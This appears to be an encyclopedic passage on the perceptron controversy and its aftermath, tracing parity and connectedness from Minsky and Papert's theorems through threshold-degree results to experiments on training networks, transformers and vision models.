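Minsky (1988) set out his own doubts in more detail that August in *ONR Final Report 1988*, written for the Office of Naval Research, which had also funded part of the San Diego work. He granted that networks learn by simple rules, often generalise usefully and tolerate noise and damage. But he conjectured that their problems would grow with their size, especially if one densely connected network had to learn different kinds of tasks, and he expected them to have great trouble with serial tasks such as counting the objects in a picture. He also objected that once a unit has added up its weighted inputs, no other part of the system can recover why the total came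 out as it did, so other programs can use the network only as a black box.

Minsky suggested fixing a stuck network by duplicating its most important hidden units, altering the copies and later removing those that had not become useful. Rumelhart and colleagues had done something similar when they added a third hidden unit to the addition network. The two sides disagreed less about the remedy than about whether it would keep working.

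The connectionists replied with arguments rather than a theorem. They said that a method without a guarantee can still succeed on the problems people care about, that spare hidden units provide ways round local minima, and that a designer can restrict the connections to suit the task, as in the T and C network. Rumelhart and colleagues reported that early results on larger problems were "very encouraging". Hinton was more cautious in *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (1989), writing that these procedures worked well on small tasks and that the next challenge was to make them learn faster and generalise better on larger ones. This conceded much of what Minsky and Papert had said about the evidence, but not what they predicted from it.

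### Papert's Snow White

Papert's essay, published the same year, is about why people find either side convincing. In his fairy tale, the science of cybernetics has two daughters. The natural sister builds models of the mind from simplified neurons, and the artificial sister builds them from computer programs. They get on well until Lord DARPA (the later name of ARPA) arrives with the largest coffers in the kingdom. The artificial sister wants the money for herself and sends Minsky and Papert to kill her rival, but they bring back a pig's heart instead of hers. Papert presented this as the connectionists' story about themselves, and he thought its romance was part of the movement's appeal.

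Papert's serious argument was against looking for one mechanism that explains all of intelligence. He accused both camps of this. Newell hoped to formulate all knowledge as rules in a single kind of program, and the connectionists hoped to get everything from networks of simple units. He called this a category error. All tigers are made of molecules, but molecular biology does not explain why they have stripes. Similarly, the mind might run entirely on neurons even if no single principle at that level explains both chess and falling in love.

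Papert used the XOR network as his example, which needed 2,232 repetitions to learn its task. He thought that believers impressed by its success and sceptics pointing to the repetitions both missed the useful question of why this task needed so many and which tasks would need more. Learning to output yes for either "one, zero" or "zero, one" is easy, but learning both in the same network is harder. He recalled the theorem that in some cases the combination can be harder than its parts by any factor. He wanted connectionists to show that their networks avoided this added difficulty before assuming that they did. Minsky made a similar argument against unified theories in *Logical vs. Analogical*, where he wrote that there is no one best way to represent knowledge.

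The essay is weaker as an explanation of the revival. Papert denied that better computers and better learning rules had revived connectionism, because the famous demonstrations "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He credited the mood of the time instead, including the glamour of supercomputers and brain science. He was right about the computers, since even the IBM 704 of 1958 could have finished the XOR run in minutes. Minsky disagreed in a report from the same year as the essay, writing that connectionist experiments needed amounts of computation that had only recently become available. But computing power would not have helped in 1970 without a learning rule to run, and Widrow had tried to train both layers and failed. Papert also did not explain why researchers who were now succeeding would need a cultural reason for their enthusiasm.

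### The evidence by 1990

By 1990 the connectionists had shown that multilayer networks could learn. The parity networks alone refuted the 1971 opinion that such machines could do little more than a low-order perceptron. Larger networks followed, including NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of Liu's essay *The perceptron controversy* puts NETtalk and the other best-known successes of the period at roughly 20,000 weights each. That is about three times the size of Minos.

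Le Cun, who had moved to Bell Laboratories, provided the best evidence against an explosion in training time. In 1989 he and his colleagues trained a network with 9,760 adjustable weights to read handwritten digits from American postcodes, using images of 256 points. After 23 passes through 7,291 examples, the network misread 5% of 2,007 new ones. It saw about 168,000 examples, 75 times as many as the XOR network, for a problem with 128 times as many inputs. The number of examples needed for a toy problem was therefore a poor guide to the number needed for a useful one. XOR and parity are unusually hard for their size, because changing any single input changes the answer.

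Minsky and Papert were right that no guarantee would come soon, since nobody had one by 1990. The digit network also depended heavily on its designers' choices. They gave its units small patches of the image and shared weights, as in the T and C experiment. This fits the 1969 book's view that learning works well when the machine's parts suit the task. Minsky and Papert's forecast about a single network learning many kinds of task was still open, because each success was on a single task.

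### Later readings

Jordan Pollack, a computer scientist who worked on neural networks, reviewed the expanded edition in 1989. He thought the field had greatly exaggerated the importance of the parity theorem, a small proof that readers had treated as the end of an entire approach. His view resembles Papert's claim that the book proved less than people took from it, and Olazaran's later account of the official history.

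MIT Press reissued the book in 2017, the year after Minsky died. Bottou (2017), a machine learning researcher, had first read it during the 1980s revival. In *Foreword (Perceptrons. Reissue of the 1988 expanded edition)*, he asked what Minsky and Papert had understood that was missing from the neural networks of the 1960s and 1980s, and probably from recent ones too. He thought that whether the book killed perceptron research was the wrong question.

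The outline of Bottou's talk *Perceptrons Revisited* (2015) suggests one answer. It contrasts computer science with cybernetics and describes the perceptron as a machine, not an algorithm. Another heading covers building on the work of others, which Bottou connects with foundation models, large networks that developers train once and then adapt to many uses. Programmers routinely build new programs out of old ones, and Minsky complained that this was difficult with networks because they were black boxes.

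## Parity and connectedness in later theory and experiments

Researchers kept using parity and connectedness as test problems long after they stopped building perceptrons. For any kind of machine, each problem raises three separate questions:

- Does some setting of the weights compute the property?
- Can training find such a setting?
- Does a machine that has learned the property on short inputs still get it right on longer ones?

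The 1969 theorems concern only what a single weighted vote can represent, not what a network can learn. Experiments in 1985 showed that networks with hidden units could learn parity through backpropagation, but only for a few input points.

### From order to threshold degree

Complexity theorists now call a predicate's order its threshold degree. Each mask is a product of inputs, so a weighted sum of masks with at most k points is a polynomial of degree at most k. The order is therefore the lowest degree of a polynomial whose sign gives the predicate's value.

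The computer scientist Alexander Sherstov traced the formal study of threshold degree to Minsky and Papert in *The intersection of two halfspaces has high threshold degree* (2009). He also explained that a computer can learn a function of low threshold degree d by treating every mask of up to d points as an input and finding the weights by linear programming, as it would for one threshold unit.

The parity theorem shows that no machine of low order can compute parity perfectly, but not how close one can come. James Aspnes, Richard Beigel, Merrick Furst and Steven Rudich settled that question in *The expressive power of voting polynomials* (1994).

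1. Look for a second polynomial q, of degree at most (n − k − 1)/2, that is zero on all those figures but not zero everywhere. One exists if there are fewer errors than q has coefficients.
2. The product pq² has degree at most n − 1, so each of its terms leaves out at least one point. By the pairing argument, its total over the odd figures equals its total over the even ones.
3. But q² is never negative, and it is zero wherever p is wrong. So pq² is zero or positive on every odd figure and zero or negative on every even one. The totals can be equal only if pq² is zero everywhere, which is impossible.

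The number of errors is therefore at least the number of masks with (n − k − 1)/2 points or fewer. When n − k is odd, a vote with equal weights for masks of equal size achieves this minimum. For 20 points:

| Order | Fewest errors among the 1,048,576 figures | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 431,910 | 58.8% |
| 5 | 137,980 | 86.8% |
| 9 | 21,700 | 97.9% |
| 19 | 1 | 99.9999% |

This result strengthens the 1969 theorem by extending it to machines that make some errors, but it also shows that such machines can be fairly accurate at low order. On a retina of 400 points, order 29 is enough for about 93% accuracy, although the vote that achieves this uses every mask of up to 29 points.

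Parity has the highest possible order, and most predicates have a lower one. Aspnes and his colleagues conjectured in 1991 that almost every function of an even number n of inputs has threshold degree exactly n/2. Anthony proved this in *Almost every Boolean function has central threshold degree* (2026). The lower bound follows from a counting argument like Cover's, because a vote limited to fewer than n/2 points per mask has too few weights to produce more than a tiny share of all labellings. The upper bound was harder, and Anthony obtained it by turning the question into one about recovering lost symbols in an error-correcting code. A typical predicate on 400 points therefore has order 200, half that of parity.

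### Two threshold functions, small circuits and large weights

Minsky and Papert proved that the AND of two predicates of order 1 can have unbounded order, but they did not determine how fast the order can grow. In *Optimal bounds for sign-representing the intersection of two halfspaces by polynomials* (2009), Sherstov proved that for some pairs of predicates it grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n, which is as fast as possible. A halfspace is a function that one threshold unit can compute. His earlier paper had proved a lower bound proportional to the square root of n.

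The threshold functions in these pairs need enormous weights. For simple majorities, such as "both boxes are more than half lit", Sherstov's earlier paper shows that the order grows only as the logarithm of n. The book's theorem holds in a much stronger form than Minsky and Papert knew for some pairs of threshold functions, but only in a fairly weak form for the kind of pair they used to prove it.

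Later work, which Sherstov cites, showed that the one-in-a-box theorem's cube-root bound on threshold degree is nearly the best possible for functions written as an OR of a moderate number of ANDs. Circuits with a few more layers of AND and OR gates can have a much higher threshold degree. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on the Threshold Degree and Sign-Rank of AC^0* (2019) constructs circuits of moderate size, with a fixed number of layers, whose threshold degree grows almost in proportion to n. Until about 2009, Minsky and Papert's averaging method was essentially the only way to prove lower bounds on threshold degree, and it works only for functions with a lot of symmetry.

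The weights can also grow much faster than the doubling the book proved for parity. *Lower Bound on Weights of Large Degree Threshold Functions* (2012) shows that when the degree is proportional to n, some functions need weights that are doubly exponential in n, so writing down even one such weight takes exponentially many digits.

### Why training misses a hidden parity

In the usual learning version of the problem, the trainer picks some of the n input bits and labels each example with the parity of those bits alone. The machine has to predict the labels of new examples without being told which bits were picked.

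Algebra can easily find the hidden subset of bits whose parity gives each example's label. Each of the n bits gets an unknown that is 1 if the bit is in the subset and 0 if not. Each example is then one linear equation, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and slightly more than n examples are usually enough to solve for all the unknowns.

Representing the answer is easy too. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, used a network with one hidden layer of 10n units, which can compute the parity of any subset. But when they trained it by gradient descent, accuracy fell as n grew, and at about 30 bits it never rose above chance in a reasonable time. Their explanation has three steps:

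1. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. A wrong guess therefore gives no hint of the right one, however many bits the two subsets share.
2. The gradient depends on the hidden subset only through correlations between the right answers and the effect of each weight on the network's output.
3. A single function cannot correlate strongly with many mutually uncorrelated functions. The squares of its correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to at most its own average square, so the average parity gets a share of at most 1/2ⁿ.

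With 30 bits, this share is about one part in a billion. A gradient estimated from m examples has a squared random error of about 1/m on the same scale, so detecting the signal would take roughly a billion examples per step, about as many as there are possible inputs. The bound holds for every architecture, so adding width or depth does not remove the problem.

Local minima, which Minsky and Papert worried about in the 1988 argument, are not the cause here. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) gives the example of a tree that computes the parity of all n bits with n − 1 nodes, each combining two values by XOR. The loss surface for training this tree has no bad local minima. But from a half-learned state, every downhill path has order at least n/2, so the surface is extremely flat where the path begins.

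Hidden subsets of only a few bits are much easier to learn. There are 4,060 ways to choose three bits out of 30, compared with about a billion subsets of any size. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak and colleagues trained several kinds of network on hidden subsets of up to four bits out of up to 30. Standard training found the subsets in a number of steps that grew as a power of the total number of bits, with a higher power for larger subsets. Accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose abruptly, but the weights for the relevant bits had been growing steadily before the rise, so training was not a random search.

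Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, updated each weight using only the sign of its gradient. They proved that with this method, a network with two layers of weights learns the parity of k out of n bits from about nᵏ⁻¹ examples, which matches the lower limit for methods that learn from averages. A wider network needs fewer steps. The network in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) contains a ready-made parity unit for every set of k − 1 bits, and one gradient is enough to identify the set whose parity, with one more bit added, matches the labels. For four bits out of 30, this takes 16,240 hidden units.

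The limit on averages does not apply to every form of gradient training. Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that a network trained on one example at a time from specially constructed starting weights can learn hidden parities of any size, and anything else an efficient algorithm can learn. These weights do not depend on the hidden subset. They make the training steps carry out an algorithm the designer has chosen, so the proof shows what is possible but has little to do with how people train networks.

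### When all the bits count

If the trainer always uses the parity of all n bits, there is only one candidate, and the argument about correlations no longer applies. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) found that learning then depends on the starting weights. Suppose each input bit is written as +1 or −1, and every hidden weight starts at +1 or −1 at random. A hidden unit's sum is then the number of positions where the input and weight match, minus the number where they differ. The number of differing positions can be calculated from this sum, and whether it is odd or even gives the parity of the input, reversed if the unit has an odd number of −1 weights. Minsky and Papert's Gamba machine for parity also worked from a count.

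When the starting weights are ±1, the network only needs to train its output weights to compute the answer. Abbe and colleagues proved that, with a suitable activation function and a number of hidden units proportional to n², one full gradient step gives perfect accuracy. This still holds if the starting weights deviate from ±1 by about 1/n. If they are instead drawn from a normal distribution, which is a common choice, the sums no longer reveal the count, and noisy gradient training stays at chance for any number of steps polynomial in n.

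### Transformers on long inputs

The transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, reads a sequence of symbols. In each layer, every position collects information from other positions through a weighted average called attention. The number of layers does not depend on the length of the input.

A transformer whose attention can pick only one position at a time cannot compute parity for inputs of every length. Attention in real transformers spreads over many positions, which removes this limit. David Chiang and Peter Cholak showed this in 2022 by setting a transformer's weights by hand to compute parity.

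Training does not find such weights easily. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, linked this difficulty to the fact that changing any one bit changes the parity. They measured how sharply a trained transformer's error rises when its weights change slightly. For parity, the rise became steeper as the inputs got longer, while for majority (whether more than half the bits are on) it hardly changed.

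Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared seven theories of what transformers can do with how small transformers performed on a range of tasks. The networks could not fit even their training examples for parity. Several of the theories had correctly classed parity as hard, but their reason was that a transformer cannot represent it, whereas the failure on training examples suggests a problem with training. The networks did learn majority, and they handled inputs longer than those in training, although theories that restrict attention to single positions had classed the task as hard. Minsky and Papert's measure also ranks parity as harder than majority, since majority has order 1 and parity has the highest order possible. Their theorems do not cover transformers, however, so they cannot explain why the networks found parity harder.

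Altabaa and colleagues found that predictions of failure were right much more often than predictions of success. Many predictions of success rest on a hand-built solution that training may never find. They also found that large pretrained language models behave differently from small transformers trained from scratch, so neither result necessarily applies to a commercial chatbot.

### Writing out the steps

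A transformer can also write intermediate results before its answer, which researchers call chain of thought. For parity, each step is then easy because it only combines one new bit with the running answer. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives upper bounds on a trained transformer's error that grow exponentially with input length if the transformer answers in one pass, but only linearly if it writes out the steps. Because these are upper bounds, they give a reason to expect success with the steps but do not prove that one pass must fail.

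*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) points out that revealing one bit of a hidden three-bit parity leaves a two-bit problem, which takes far fewer examples to learn.

A transformer that learns to write out intermediate steps may still fail on inputs longer than those it was trained on. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, trained transformers with 25 million weights on parity with inputs of up to 30 bits, then tested them on up to 60. Accuracy collapsed on the longer inputs when the steps were written in a standard format, but a different format kept the networks reliable at twice the training length.

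In the successful format, the network writes "even" and then one more word for each 1 in the input, alternating between "odd" and "even". For the input 1101, it writes "even, odd, even, odd", and the last word is the answer. Stopping at the right word only requires comparing the number of words written with the number of 1s. Like majority, this is a comparison of two counts, which transformers learn well.

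Kraus and colleagues also proved that a transformer with a fixed vocabulary and the usual ways of marking positions can reliably extend its written steps to longer inputs only for problems that a moderately sized network of threshold units, with a fixed number of layers, could solve directly. Parity is one of these problems, as the Gamba machine shows. This limit disappears if the transformer can attach a unique label to each item in the input and use it to find the item again. Adding such labels improved performance on harder tasks, such as tracking the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements.

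### Connected graphs

Most recent experiments on connectedness use graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. In *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), Abbe and Sandon had predicted that deep learning would struggle to tell whether some graphs are connected, although a simple search along the edges answers the question quickly.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, worked out how far a simplified transformer can follow a path. Each layer multiplies three copies of its current table of which nodes can reach which, so the distance it covers triples. With L layers it can handle every graph in which connected nodes are at most 3ᴸ steps apart, and they proved that it can go no further if its weights are not negative. A chain of 1,000 nodes would need seven layers.

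Transformers that could represent a solution to connectedness did not always learn it. Ye and colleagues trained standard two-layer transformers on random 20-node graphs to predict which pairs of nodes were connected. The transformers got nearly every new random graph entirely right. They got almost none entirely right when the graphs were made of two separate ten-node chains or two separate groups of ten fully connected nodes. The ends of a ten-node chain are nine steps apart, which is within the range of two layers.

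In the simplified transformer, Ye and colleagues traced this to a shortcut in which the network predicts that two nodes are connected if both have many edges. In random graphs this prediction is usually correct. Training examples with paths too long for the network push it toward the shortcut, because the proper method fails on them. When they removed those examples, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the proper method. So adding more varied training examples can make a network worse if its layers can't handle them.

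*Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) found that the type of graph matters too. Accuracy on grids approached 100% as the grids grew, but transformers did not learn the task on sets of separate chains, which offer fewer connected pairs to learn from.

### Connected figures in images

*Chain-of-Sketch* (Lotfi, Fini and colleagues, 2024) includes two visual tasks modelled on Minsky and Papert's connectedness problem. In one, lines join an even number of dots into either one loop or two loops of equal size. Minsky and Papert had used the same choice between one loop and two to link connectedness with parity. A machine has to take account of at least half of the dots to tell the two cases apart, because any smaller number gives no information about the answer.

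Lotfi and colleagues first tried three OpenAI models on 1,000 pictures of each size, without letting them run code. Guessing would score 50%, with a margin of about three points either way:

| Dots | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 61.9% | 68.9% | 63.4% |
| 8 | 51.6% | 55.4% | 54.7% |
| 10 | 49.9% | 50.5% | 49.8% |

Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI has since released much stronger ones, so the scores say little about current systems.

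They then trained vision transformers, which split a picture into patches, on a million examples of each task. Networks with 22 million to 632 million weights never did better than chance when they had to answer directly. Results improved when the networks also had to draw a sketch, a copy of the picture with one of the loops coloured in, and large networks learned the task with 24 dots. During training, these networks coloured one dot first, then its neighbours, then the next dots along the loop, although the training examples showed only the finished sketch.

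A third version drew the sketch in stages. The same network ran repeatedly, coloured a little more of the loop each time, and decided for itself when to stop. It needed fewer weights than the version that drew the whole sketch at once, and it did much better on pictures harder than its training examples:

| Task | Training examples | Harder test examples | Whole sketch at once | Sketch in stages |
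|---|---|---|---|---|
| One loop or two | 12 dots | More than 12 dots | 64.8% | 88.2% |
| Is there a route through the maze? | Short routes | Longer routes | 54.4% | 99.8% |
| Parity of the objects in one row | 2 to 4 objects | 5 objects | 48.6% | 82.2% |

Both versions scored above 99% on pictures like those in training, so these scores did not show which one would fail on larger pictures. The version that worked in stages had learned a single step that it could repeat as often as needed, so it used more computation on harder pictures, while the other version had to process every picture in one pass.
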